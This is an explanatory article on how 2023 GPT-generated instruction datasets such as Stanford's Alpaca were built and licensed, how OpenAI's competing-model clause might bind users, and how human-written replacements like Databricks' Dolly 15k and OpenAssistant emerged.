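# Non-commercial licensing of GPT-generated instruction datasets in 2023

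## How the 2023 datasets were generated and licensed

An instruction dataset is a collection of requests paired with good answers, which developers use to train a language model to follow instructions. In 2023 many research groups built such datasets cheaply by having one of OpenAI's GPT models write the answers. OpenAI's terms of use forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, and partly for that reason some groups released their data for non-commercial use only. Others released GPT-generated data under licences that allowed commercial use.

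The best-known case is Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford University researchers announced on 13 March 2023 along with its 52,000 training examples. Within weeks, they had published those examples under two incompatible licences.

### Instruction tuning, distillation and licences

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. It can then complete a paragraph, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning trains the model further on an instruction dataset, which pairs requests with good answers. For a request x and an answer made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to y_T, training lowers the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) over all the tokens. This makes each token of the answer more probable, given the request and the tokens before it.

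Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Training on GPT-generated datasets is a simple form of distillation. The student learns only from text that the teacher produced, so the developer needs only an account with the company that runs the teacher, not access to its parameters.

A licence is permission from whoever holds the rights in a work, usually copyright, and applies to anyone who receives a copy. Terms of use are a contract that a customer accepts to use a service. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) class OpenAI's terms as a contract, not a licence. A GPT-generated dataset can therefore come with both the licence its makers chose and OpenAI's contract with the customer who generated the text.

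### How Stanford made Alpaca

When Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released their model, *Alpaca* explained that university groups studying instruction-following models in early 2023 needed a strong pretrained model and good instruction data. Meta had just met the first need by releasing LLaMA, a family of pretrained language models, for non-commercial use. For the data, the Stanford group adapted Self-Instruct, a method published in December 2022 by Yizhong Wang and colleagues, in which people write a small set of examples and an existing language model produces many more in the same style.

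The Stanford group started from the 175 pairs of instructions and answers that people had written for Self-Instruct. For each request to OpenAI's service, a program picked some of these at random and put them in a numbered list under a prompt for 20 diverse task instructions. The prompt also required varied verbs, a mix of questions and commands, and no tasks that a text model cannot do, such as waking someone at 5 p.m. The list stopped after the human-written examples, so OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 continued it. The model wrote the instruction, the answer and any input needed (such as an article to summarise) for nearly every example in the dataset.

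The program then filtered the results. The code in Taori and colleagues' first upload drops instructions with three or fewer words or more than 150, those that start with "Write a program", and those with keywords that suggest a task unsuited to a language model. To remove near-duplicates, it also drops any new instruction with a ROUGE-L score above 0.7 against an earlier one. For two instructions of m and n words, the score is 2L/(m + n), where L is the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Two ten-word instructions that share eight words in order score 0.8, so the program keeps only the older one.

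None of these filters tested whether an answer was correct. The group conceded in the dataset's documentation that some instructions might not make sense and might have no good answer.

Most of the savings came from simplifying Self-Instruct. The original method used davinci, an older OpenAI model, and generated two or three examples for each instruction. The Stanford Alpaca repository, which holds the group's code and data, lists the changes: a newer teacher model, a more explicit prompt, 20 instructions per request, one example per instruction, and no separate treatment of classification tasks. This produced 52,002 examples for less than $500, or under a cent each. About 40% of them have an input separate from the instruction.

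Fine-tuning was even cheaper. The group trained the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA for three passes through the data in batches of 128 examples, or roughly 1,200 updates. This took three hours on eight A100 graphics processors and would have cost less than $100 at most cloud providers.

### The comparison with text-davinci-003

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and its teacher model, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. They used the Self-Instruct test set, which covers everyday requests such as writing emails, posting on social media and working with productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

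Taori and colleagues were surprised by the result and acknowledged that the test might be limited in scale and diversity. With 179 comparisons, and treating each as independent, a 50% win rate has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a modest advantage for either model. The judges had also built one of the two models. The group had trained only one Alpaca model at each size, so it could not tell how much the outcome would vary between training runs.

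Another problem is that the judges could have preferred an answer because it read well, and the Stanford group itself found Alpaca's answers generally well written but often false. It described invented facts as a common failure "even compared to text-davinci-003". Asked for the capital of Tanzania, Alpaca named Dar es Salaam, which lost that status to Dodoma in 1974. The 90–89 score is decent evidence that $600 could produce a model that wrote like text-davinci-003 on short, single requests, but much weaker evidence that Alpaca knew as much.

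### Why Stanford barred commercial use

Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research and gave three reasons. Alpaca was built on LLaMA and inherited its non-commercial licence. The training data came from text-davinci-003, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models. The group also had not designed adequate safety measures for general use.

Of the three grounds for barring commercial use, only OpenAI's terms applied to the 52,000 examples themselves. LLaMA's licence and the lack of safety measures concerned the chatbot. The dataset contains nothing from LLaMA, and a company could have used it to tune another model and added its own safeguards.

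LLaMA's licence shaped how the group released Alpaca. It published the data and code first and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the trained parameters. Later it released only a "weight diff", the numerical difference between Alpaca's parameters and LLaMA's, which is useless without a copy of LLaMA from Meta. The group also took down its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

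### Two licences for the same data

The announcement barred commercial use, but the licence file that Stanford uploaded with the data on the same day permitted it. The file contained the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By), which requires users to credit the source and, in Section 3.1, grants rights that "explicitly include commercial use". Taori and colleagues also named ODC-By as the licence in the datasheet, a document in the same upload that describes how they made the data, but wrote there that nobody should use the data commercially in competition with OpenAI. The model card, a similar document about the chatbot, put the data under a third licence, Apache 2.0, a software licence that also permits commercial use.

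The apparent contradiction is smaller for ODC-By because that licence covers only the rights in a database as a collection, not the rights in its individual items. Its preamble states that other rights, such as those under private contracts, may also apply. On this reading, Stanford licensed its own rights in the collection without affecting OpenAI's claims. But someone who read only the licence file would have found no mention of OpenAI.

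The group then switched the data to CC BY-NC 4.0, the Creative Commons licence that requires credit and excludes commercial use. The history of the Stanford Alpaca repository shows that the switch came before the group added a licence for the weight diff. File dates in another copy of Stanford Alpaca put the change no later than about April 2023, so the permissive licence lasted only weeks. CC BY-NC defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". It therefore excludes more uses than the datasheet, which ruled out only commercial use that competed with OpenAI. A hospital that tuned a model for its own paying patients would not obviously be competing with OpenAI, but it might well violate CC BY-NC.

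The switch did not cancel the earlier permission. Section 9.5 of ODC-By lets the owner release a database on new terms, but the old licence stays in force. Under section 4.4, anyone who receives a copy from an existing user is offered a licence on the same terms. On the text of the licence, a developer who downloaded the data in the first weeks could therefore keep using it commercially and pass it on, subject to whatever OpenAI's terms required. The Alpaca-LoRA developers, whose project reproduces Alpaca with a cheaper form of fine-tuning and includes a copy of the data, relied on the original licence in this way in *Clarify that dataset is still ODC-By*.

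Stanford also never made the licence consistent across its own files. The datasheet in the later version of the Stanford Alpaca repository still names ODC-By. Other people's copies added to the confusion. Eight days after the release, one programmer started AlpacaDataCleaned, a corrected edition of the data. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of software projects, lists AlpacaDataCleaned under Apache 2.0, though that label may cover only the code. On the data-sharing site Hugging Face, the user harry85 put the MIT licence, another permissive software licence, on an upload named *alpaca-cleaned*.

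| Where the data or its description appears | Licence named | Commercial use of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's first licence file, 13 March 2023 | ODC-By | Allowed |
| Stanford's datasheet, first and later versions | ODC-By | Allowed unless it competes with OpenAI |
| Stanford's model card | Apache 2.0 | Allowed |
| Stanford's later README and licence file | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Barred |
| Copy in Alpaca-LoRA | ODC-By | Allowed |
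| AlpacaDataCleaned | Apache 2.0 | Allowed, if the licence covers the data |
| harry85's upload | MIT | Allowed |

### Other datasets from the same kind of source

Alpaca was one of many such datasets, and the table below compares it with five others. The sizes and average answer lengths come from Mahari and colleagues, except for the first version of GPT4All, a chatbot from the start-up Nomic AI. According to The Decoder's *The Alpaca formula*, Nomic AI trained it on 430,000 answers selected from a million.

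| Dataset | Teacher | Examples | Average answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | davinci | 83,000 | 104 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 66,000 | 68 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 | 270 |
| GPT-4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 55,000 | 543 |
| GPT4All | GPT-3.5-turbo | 430,000; later edition 809,000 | about 1,000 (later edition) |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT | 77,000 | about 1,000 |

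The newer chat models wrote much longer answers than the older ones, and models trained on their outputs learn to write answers of similar length. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca gave shorter answers than ChatGPT because text-davinci-003, which generated its training data, did too.

Unlike the other datasets, ShareGPT came from a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. Vicuna, another chatbot based on LLaMA, was trained on conversations from the site. Real users had written the requests, so the exchanges were longer and covered whatever those users wanted. The people who collected the conversations had not necessarily generated any of them.

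A dataset's licence depended a good deal on how its makers read OpenAI's terms and how carefully others copied it. The same 52,000 Alpaca examples circulated under four licences. The licensing of WizardCoder, a 2023 model for writing programs, is a similar case. Mahari and colleagues point out that the model's developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI outputs.

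### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

Mahari and colleagues, a group of lawyers and machine-learning researchers, examined 1,858 datasets to measure how common such problems were. The datasets came from 44 widely used collections of instruction data and similar material. For each one, they gathered the licences on GitHub, on Hugging Face, in the accompanying paper and elsewhere, then looked for a licence that the makers had attached to the data and not only to the code. If a dataset had several licences, they counted the strictest.

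The most common licence was CC BY-SA 4.0, a share-alike licence, at 15.7% of all licences recorded. OpenAI's terms of use, a single company's customer contract, came second at 12.3%, ahead of CC BY 4.0 at 11.6%.

Licence labels on the sharing sites were often missing or wrong. Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets. The auditors found its label too permissive in 27% of cases, compared with 29% on GitHub and 16% on Papers with Code, a site that linked research papers to their code and data. They attributed this mainly to contributors mistaking the licence on a project's code for a licence on its data, the same ambiguity as in AlpacaDataCleaned.

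The 27% includes missing labels as well as wrong ones. By the auditors' counts, 432 of the 1,858 datasets were for non-commercial or academic use only. Hugging Face showed 122 of these as open to commercial use and gave no licence for another 217. Nearly all the rest of the 27% were 164 datasets for which Hugging Face listed a commercial licence but the auditors found no licence from the makers. A business that relied on the site's labels would thus have wrongly taken a little over a quarter of the restricted datasets, not a quarter of all datasets, to be free for commercial use.

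In the audit, non-commercial and academic-only datasets made up 61% of those released in 2023, compared with an average of 20% in earlier years. Their share had not exceeded a third in any year before 2023.

The 61% figure depends on counting OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. Mahari and colleagues did this for simplicity and because OpenAI clearly meant to discourage competing commercial use, but they noted that the terms might not bind people who had not generated the data themselves. About 220 of the audited datasets (12%) contained annotations from OpenAI's models, a number equal to about half of the 432 restricted datasets. The choice probably has a larger effect on the figure for 2023 alone, since so much of the GPT-generated data dates from that year. If the terms did not bind third parties, 61% is an upper estimate.

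Even if OpenAI's terms were disregarded, the share of datasets restricted to non-commercial use would not fall all the way back to 20%. Some makers of GPT-generated data, including Stanford, had attached their own non-commercial licences, which would still count. Another part of the rise has little to do with OpenAI. Before 2022, between about 50% and 80% of datasets had no licence, compared with only 12% in 2023. Researchers had started to state their conditions, some of which were restrictive.

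Counting datasets understates what companies lost access to by respecting the restrictions. Restricted datasets covered 3.4 types of task on average, compared with 1.7 for commercially usable ones. Creative writing, brainstorming, explanation and reasoning were concentrated in the restricted group, while short answers, translation and classification were easier to get for commercial use. Models had generated about 45% of the restricted datasets and about 13% of the commercial ones. Businesses therefore could not safely use a disproportionate share of the data best suited to training a general chatbot, which is why Databricks soon had its own employees write Dolly 15k.

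It is less certain how far a dataset's licence extends to a model trained on it. In a later notice, Stanford asks people not to use models trained on the Alpaca data outside research. But most of the licences in the audit were written for software or creative works, and they govern copies and adaptations. Mahari and colleagues consider it unsettled whether a trained model is an adaptation of its training data. They think United States fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, is less likely to cover instruction datasets than ordinary web pages, because people make instruction datasets specifically to train models. If they are right, a company that trained on CC BY-NC data could have breached the licence by copying the data during training, even if the finished model counts as a new work.

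## What OpenAI's terms prohibited and whom they bound

Research groups chose the licences on their own datasets. OpenAI's restriction was a term in its contract with customers, so it covered different uses and bound different people than those licences did.

### The terms of March 2023

Section 2(c)(iii) of OpenAI's March 2023 *Terms of Use*, the competing-model clause, prohibits customers from using "output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Section 3(a) transfers OpenAI's rights in the output to the customer, provided that the customer complies with the terms. The customer may then use the output for any purpose, including sale and publication.

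ScanCode LicenseDB's *OpenAI Terms of Use 20230314*, an entry in a catalogue of licences, dates this text to 14 March, one day after Stanford released Alpaca. An earlier version must have contained a similar prohibition, because the Stanford group cited one in its release announcement, though the wording may have been different.

OpenAI therefore had no general objection to commercial use. The terms did not define "compete", and they made no exception for research or for models that developers gave away. They also did not require a customer who published output to pass the restriction on to readers.

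### Later versions of the clause

By August 2023, OpenAI had separate terms for businesses and for developers who used its API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 28 August, prohibit using output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's "products and services", with two exceptions. Customers may use output to fine-tune models that OpenAI offers for fine-tuning. They may also use it to build models that mainly classify or organise data, as long as they do not distribute those models or sell access to them. The examples are classifiers, which sort items into categories, and embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers that software can compare.

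The August terms also changed ownership of the output by assigning the customer all of OpenAI's rights in it, "if any", without making this depend on compliance. A customer who broke the competing-model clause would be in breach of contract but would still own the output.

OpenAI left the clause unchanged in its business terms of 14 November 2023. In its Services Agreement of 1 May 2025, OpenAI moved the two exceptions into a definition of "Permitted Exception" and kept their substance.

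*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) compares several clauses from other companies that were broader than OpenAI's. Microsoft barred customers of its Copilot service from using the service's data to create or improve any other AI service, whether or not it competed. Meta's licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model, prohibited using its output to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the name of any model improved with Llama output.

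### Why a non-commercial licence does not match the clause

A non-commercial licence such as CC BY-NC 4.0 prohibits uses that are mainly for commercial advantage, while OpenAI's clause prohibits uses that produce a model competing with OpenAI. The table compares the two for someone bound by both.

| Use of the data | CC BY-NC 4.0 | OpenAI's clause |
|---|---|---|
| Selling copies of the dataset | Barred | Allowed |
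| Training a private model to sort a company's own customer emails | Probably barred | Allowed, expressly so from August 2023 |
| Training a general chatbot and giving it away | Allowed | Probably barred |
| Training a general chatbot and selling access | Barred | Barred |

The third row is the least certain, because a court might read "compete" to mean only commercial rivalry. But ChatGPT also had a free version, and a good free chatbot could take users from it. Restricting Alpaca to academic research made a complaint from OpenAI less likely, but did not clearly put it outside the clause.

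A group that wanted its licence to match OpenAI's terms would have had to include the competing-model clause. Stanford's datasheet came close to including that clause, but the licence Stanford chose did not contain it.

### Who owns GPT-generated text

Whether either restriction can reach people who never dealt with OpenAI depends largely on copyright, which, unlike a contract, binds everyone.

Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that OpenAI probably has no copyright in its models' output. In March 2023 the US Copyright Office stated that it would not register material that a machine produces without creative input from a human author. Its example was a user asking for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user chooses the subject and style, but the system determines the rhymes, wording and structure.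 The Office compared the prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist and concluded that such a poem has no human author.

Henderson and Lemley add that if anyone has a copyright, it is more likely to be the user, who may have written a creative prompt or heavily edited the results. The Copyright Office registered a graphic novel with AI-generated pictures on this basis, protecting the book as a compilation but excluding the individual pictures.

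The same reasoning weakens the research groups' own licences, because a licence like CC BY-NC has little force over text that nobody owns. Mahari and colleagues assume that dataset makers have some copyright, at least in what they wrote themselves and possibly in the collection as a whole. They also note that the European Union gives database makers separate rights. Stanford's researchers wrote Alpaca's prompt and filtering rules, but a program chose nearly all the examples. Under US law, Stanford therefore has a thin claim to the collection and almost none to any single answer.

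### One dataset and three parties

Suppose a university laboratory opens an OpenAI account in April 2023, generates 50,000 answers and publishes them under CC BY-NC 4.0. A stranger downloads the file, corrects some mistakes and posts the corrected version. A company then trains a general chatbot on that version and sells access to the chatbot.

**The laboratory** has a contract with OpenAI and would break the competing-model clause if it trained a rival chatbot itself. Whether publishing the data also breaks the clause is less clear. Mahari and colleagues think it might be a breach of contract because, although publication does not directly compete with OpenAI, the laboratory could foresee that others would use the data to build competing models.

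The wording favours the laboratory because the clause forbids using output to develop certain models, while section 3(a) lists publication as a permitted use. Henderson and Lemley also note that AI companies generally do not stop customers from sharing output. They think OpenAI might have a claim if the laboratory had worked with the company to get around the terms. An email in which the company asked for data to train a ChatGPT rival would therefore matter much more than the upload itself.

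People did not agree to OpenAI's terms by downloading a dataset that someone else had generated. This is the developer Eric Hartford's central point in *Demystifying OpenAI's Terms of Use with Regards to Dataset Licenses*. He argues that the terms bind the user who generated the data, that this user owns the output and can release it under a permissive licence, and that anyone who receives it may then train a competing model. Hartford makes models himself, so he has an interest in the answer, but Henderson and Lemley agree with him on the main point. Courts have sometimes enforced conditions attached to a physical object or a copy of a program, but OpenAI attaches no such conditions to the text it returns.

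Hartford overlooks that the stranger may have an OpenAI account too. The March 2023 clause covers "output from the Services", not just output that the customer requested. Read literally, it would stop any OpenAI customer from building a rival with GPT-generated text, even text from someone else's account. The August business terms are narrower. They apply the clause to "Output", defined as what the customer and its own users receive in response to their input, and state that responses generated for other users are not the customer's output. A business that downloaded the data after that change would have a much better defence.

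In theory, the stranger could also be liable under copyright law. If the laboratory had broken the March terms, the transfer of rights in section 3(a) might have failed, leaving OpenAI with any copyright in the answers. OpenAI could then sue anyone who copied them, provided the answers were protected by copyright at all. The laboratory could also object if the stranger reposted the file under a licence that allowed commercial use, but only to the extent that the laboratory owned rights in the collection.

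OpenAI would most want to stop the company, but the company has the weakest contractual connection to OpenAI. If it has no account, or only one under the later business terms, the competing-model clause probably does not apply to this data. The company has a clearer problem under CC BY-NC, because it copied the file for a commercial purpose. The laboratory might therefore have a better claim against the company than OpenAI does, although the laboratory suffered no obvious loss.

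Mahari and colleagues leave open whether OpenAI could bring other claims against such a company, including unfair competition and misappropriation. Henderson and Lemley are more doubtful. Courts have dismissed unfair competition and similar claims in generative AI cases because copyright law overrides them. Breaking terms of use is also not enough to count as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the Supreme Court narrowed that law in 2021.

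### Whether copyright law overrides the clause

Even the laboratory, which did agree to the terms, might have a defence called preemption. Contracts in the United States are mostly governed by state law, and section 301(a) of the federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to those of a copyright owner, such as the exclusive right to copy a work. To decide whether a state claim is preempted, most courts ask whether it requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

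Federal appeals courts disagree about what this means for contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a contract, packaged with software, that barred commercial use of a database. It held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright. On that view, the customer's agreement is the extra element, so copyright law almost never overrides a contract.

The Second Circuit, based in New York, took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius ran a website where fans transcribed song lyrics. It accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying the transcriptions and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it could not sue for copyright infringement. The court rejected the contract claim because Genius was trying to control copying and reuse, which copyright law already covers.

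Henderson and Lemley consider *Genius* almost exactly the same situation as distillation, because OpenAI would also be using a contract to control text it does not own. The comparison is good, but the uses differ in an important way. Google displayed the transcriptions to the public, a classic use of a copyrighted work. OpenAI lets its customers copy, publish and sell output, and objects only when they use it to build a competitor. A court could treat that purpose as the extra element. Henderson and Lemley accept a similar argument for some safety terms, such as a ban on impersonating real people, but think it is weaker for a term meant to limit competition.

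Henderson and Lemley's argument also has to account for the text being machine-written. Preemption covers only the kinds of work that copyright law deals with, so if machine-written text isn't one of them, copyright law might not override contracts about it. Henderson and Lemley know of no case that directly settles this. They reply that facts have no human author either, yet courts have overridden state-law claims over facts in written works. Most courts would probably accept this reply, though the Eleventh Circuit reasoned differently about ideas in 2004.

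OpenAI's choice of law makes the outcome harder to predict. The March 2023 terms apply California law and send court cases to San Francisco, where federal appeals go to the Ninth Circuit. Henderson and Lemley say the Ninth Circuit "perhaps" rejects *ProCD*, while an earlier review they cite listed it among the courts that follow the case. So neither of the two leading cases would control the result.

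A more recent decision from a federal trial court in Northern California favours the customer. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), the social network X sued a company that had collected and sold public posts against X's terms. X did not own the posts, and Judge William Alsup ruled that it could not use contract law to build a private copyright system, because this would take away uses that Congress meant to leave open. He applied a broader kind of preemption, which bars state-law claims that get in the way of the purposes of federal law. *ProCD* did not address this kind of preemption, so courts that follow *ProCD* could still adopt it.

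Alsup's reasoning may not help every OpenAI customer. He was concerned with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and left aside contracts negotiated between sophisticated parties. A large company that had negotiated its own agreement with OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the ruling than a student who clicked through a sign-up page. European customers might not be able to rely on it at all. Under the 2025 Services Agreement, Irish law governs contracts with customers in the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, and a defence based on the US Copyright Act has no obvious application under Irish law.

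Customers could also use competition law to challenge OpenAI's restriction on competing. Henderson and Lemley rank clauses against competing as the least likely of all AI terms to survive in court, partly because California voids agreements not to compete. OpenAI could answer that its customers remain free to compete as long as they get their training data elsewhere. That reply is reasonable while other good data exists, but weaker if every leading provider uses the same clause.

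### The best case for enforcement

OpenAI's strongest case would be against a company that opened an account, clearly accepted the terms, collected outputs in bulk and used them to train and sell a rival chatbot. The company would be a party to the contract, and its product would clearly "compete" with OpenAI's. Henderson and Lemley, who are generally sceptical of these terms, concede that some may be enforceable against people who agreed to them, especially in courts that follow *ProCD*.

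Winning a lawsuit might not bring OpenAI much money. Under the August 2023 business terms, a customer who breaks the clause can owe lost profits, which the contract excludes for most other breaches. But the customer's total liability cannot exceed what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months, unless it acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a group had spent $500, roughly the cost of Alpaca's data, OpenAI would have to prove such conduct to recover more than $500. The March terms did not cap the customer's liability, but OpenAI would still have to show its losses from the breach.

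A court order to stop using the data or the model could be worth more to OpenAI. In the March terms, customers acknowledge that a breach may cause irreparable harm and that OpenAI may seek such an order. OpenAI can also suspend an account without going to court. Suspension costs little and needs no ruling on copyright, but it doesn't affect data the customer has already collected.

When Henderson and Lemley published their article in 2025, no AI company had sought damages or a court order under terms like these, or done anything more than suspend accounts. They suggest that the companies had good reason to hold back. AI developers train models on material from websites, sometimes against those sites' terms, so if OpenAI persuaded a court to enforce its clause, website owners could use the ruling against it. If OpenAI lost, customers would know they could ignore the clause. An untested clause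 still discourages cautious businesses, which may prefer to avoid a lawsuit even if they expect to win.

The terms also make a public ruling less likely. The March 2023 version sends most disputes to private arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days, although OpenAI can still ask a court to stop unauthorised use of its services. OpenAI could therefore win or lose a claim for damages against a customer without setting a precedent. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found arbitration clauses in the terms of 51% of the 86 AI tools it studied.

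## Dolly 15k and other replacements for GPT-generated data

On 24 March 2023, eleven days after Stanford released Alpaca, the data and AI software company Databricks announced Dolly, a chatbot trained on Alpaca's data. Customers asked whether they could use Dolly commercially, so Databricks had its employees write a replacement dataset, which it published on 12 April.

### Dolly 1.0

In *Hello Dolly*, Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) describe making Dolly by tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021 by the research group EleutherAI, for 30 minutes on one machine. Asked for a short advert for a used camera, the original GPT-J produced text that veered into suggesting the sale was a scam, while Dolly produced a usable advert, though it also listed *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice when recommending five books. From examples like these, Conover and colleagues suggested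 that ChatGPT might owe much of its quality to instruction data rather than to a larger or better underlying pretrained model.

Dolly 1.0 was built on GPT-J, whose Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, so LLaMA's licence did not restrict it. Databricks still wrote in the model's documentation that it was only for research and "not licensed for commercial use", and pointed out that the Alpaca data carried a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence. The 52,000 Alpaca examples alone were therefore enough to keep a chatbot out of commercial products. Conover and colleagues did not mention this restriction when they announced Dolly as a model that every company could own and customise.

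The documentation for Dolly 1.0 cited Stanford's licence on the data, but three weeks later Databricks blamed OpenAI's terms, so the case does not show which restriction mattered more. In *Free Dolly* (2023), the announcement of the replacement, Databricks answered a question about commercial use with "probably not", citing OpenAI's competing-model clause. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, simply told SiliconANGLE (2023) "no". "Probably not" was the better answer, since the clause may not have bound Databricks, which had not generated the data. But Databricks sells software to other businesses and had little reason to test the point on its customers' behalf.

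When Dolly 1.0 came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) regretted that Databricks had reused "license-encumbered" examples. He expected someone to recreate them soon without the license restrictions, and Databricks did so 19 days later.

### How Databricks made Dolly 15k

Dolly 15k contains about 15,000 records, which Databricks credits to more than 5,000 employees, or roughly three each. Databricks based the project on InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 work on teaching GPT-3 to follow instructions with human-written answers. It took its target size from the InstructGPT paper, which describes about 13,000 such answers.

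Seven of the dataset's eight task categories came from the same paper. Databricks' documentation lists them as brainstorming, classification, creative generation, summarisation, extracting information from a passage, answering questions from a passage (closed QA) and answering questions without one (open QA). Databricks added the eighth, a free-form category.

To get enough records, the company ran the collection as a contest. It also kept the guidelines short so that more people would finish, accepting that employees might apply them less consistently. Halfway through, it began letting employees answer questions their colleagues had written. They had to choose a question they could reasonably expect to answer correctly and rephrase it.

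Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI for the questions or the answers, and not to take material from any website except Wikipedia. For some categories, contributors pasted in a Wikipedia passage as reference text. Wikipedia's text was under CC BY-SA 3.0, a share-alike licence, and Databricks released the whole dataset under the same terms. A business can therefore train on Dolly 15k and sell the result, but if it publishes an edited version of the dataset, it must credit the source and keep the licence. At least one copy of the documentation, on the code-sharing site DagsHub, gives the licence as CC BY-SA 3.0 in its text but lists CC BY 3.0, which has no share-alike rule, in its header.

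Nellis and Hu report in *Databricks releases free data for training AI models for commercial use* that Ghodsi estimated the cost at millions of dollars. Even one million dollars would come to about $67 a record, compared with less than a cent for Alpaca. He presumably counted staff time, so the figure is rough, but the difference is too large for that to matter. Databricks could justify the expense because it hoped companies would use the free data to build AI systems on its platform, but a university group would have had no such return.

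Ghodsi also acknowledged that the data reflected a workforce that skews male, and did not claim that it was unbiased.

### What Dolly 2.0 did badly

Databricks used the new records to tune Pythia, an openly licensed EleutherAI model with 12 billion parameters, and called the result Dolly 2.0. Databricks says in the model's documentation that Dolly 2.0 is not state of the art and struggles with complicated sentences, programming, mathematics, facts, dates, open-ended questions, lists of a set length, humour and imitating a style. It also lacks some abilities of "the original model", apparently Dolly 1.0, such as formatting a letter properly.

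Databricks published scores on seven multiple-choice tests, and Dolly 2.0 averaged lower than Dolly 1.0 (56.8% against 58.3%) despite having twice as many parameters. The base models explain part of this, since untuned GPT-J scored slightly higher than untuned Pythia. But Alpaca's data also added 1.7 points to GPT-J's average, while Dolly 15k added only 0.8 to Pythia's. The largest loss came on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Pythia fell from 67% to 57% after training on Dolly 15k, while GPT-J rose from 66% to 69% after training on Alpaca.

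The company suspected that the size and composition of the two datasets were responsible, but said this needed more study. None of the seven tests measures how well a model handles open-ended requests, which is what instruction data is mainly for.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

While Databricks could pay its staff, OpenAssistant, a project organised by the German non-profit LAION, relied on more than 13,500 volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting dataset of 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, which the project released under a permissive licence.

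Each conversation is a tree. One volunteer wrote an opening request, several others wrote competing replies, and each reply could lead to further exchanges. Other volunteers labeled messages for spam and quality and ranked the replies from best to worst. Because the work was split this way, nobody had to write a whole conversation, and a volunteer could leave without wasting anyone else's effort. Contributors earned points when other people ranked their replies highly.

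By early 2023 it was hard to be sure that people had written the answers. The project's guidelines forbade pasting in text from ChatGPT, and moderators banned people they caught and deleted their contributions. The organisers also searched for phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues concede that these measures could not remove all ChatGPT text. The dataset also includes 8,576 messages known to be synthetic, about 5% of the total. Dolly 15k was also hard to verify, since Databricks relied largely on employees following an instruction. No one can prove that either dataset is free of OpenAI's output, though a volunteer breaking the rules is very different from a project deliberately generating 52,000 examples.

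The volunteers were not typical users either. In a survey with 270 responses, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of people also wrote much of the data.

Kilcher and colleagues report that tuning on the conversations consistently improved on the base models, but the gains in their scores were uneven. On a set of standard language tests, Pythia stayed at 60.3%, while Falcon, a larger open-weight model, rose from 72.3% to 74.0%. One Falcon version earned a higher rating than ChatGPT in head-to-head comparisons of answers but solved only 9% of the problems in a programming test, compared with 72% for ChatGPT.

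### MosaicML's two chat models

MosaicML, a start-up that Databricks bought later in 2023, showed how the choice of data determined a model's licence. On 5 May it released MPT-7B, a base model that anyone could use commercially, and three tuned versions. One was for reading and writing long stories. The table compares the other two.

| | MPT-7B-Instruct | MPT-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning data | Dolly 15k and part of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | ShareGPT, HC3, Alpaca, Evol-Instruct and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data |
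| Licence | CC BY-SA 3.0 | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 |
| Commercial use | Allowed | Barred |

Four of the datasets behind MPT-7B-Chat contain text from OpenAI's models, and Willison connected the model's non-commercial licence to that data when the model came out. The model's page at first named both a non-commercial licence and Apache 2.0, but it was corrected the same day, according to MosaicML's *mpt-7b-chat* (2023) records.

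Databricks' *Introducing MPT-7B* recounts that MosaicML liked Dolly's licence but wanted more data for the commercial version, MPT-7B-Instruct. Adding examples from Anthropic quadrupled the dataset and kept the right to commercial use. About three quarters of the examples therefore came from Anthropic, whose own language models had written the assistant's side of those conversations. MPT-7B-Instruct could be used commercially, even though people had not written all of its data, because Anthropic had published its examples for others to use.

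The two companies also treated the share-alike condition differently. MosaicML (2023) put Dolly 15k's licence on the trained model, as if the model were an adaptation of the data. Microsoft's Azure catalogue lists Dolly 2.0 under Apache 2.0, which has no such condition.

### Human-written and GPT-generated data on the same base model

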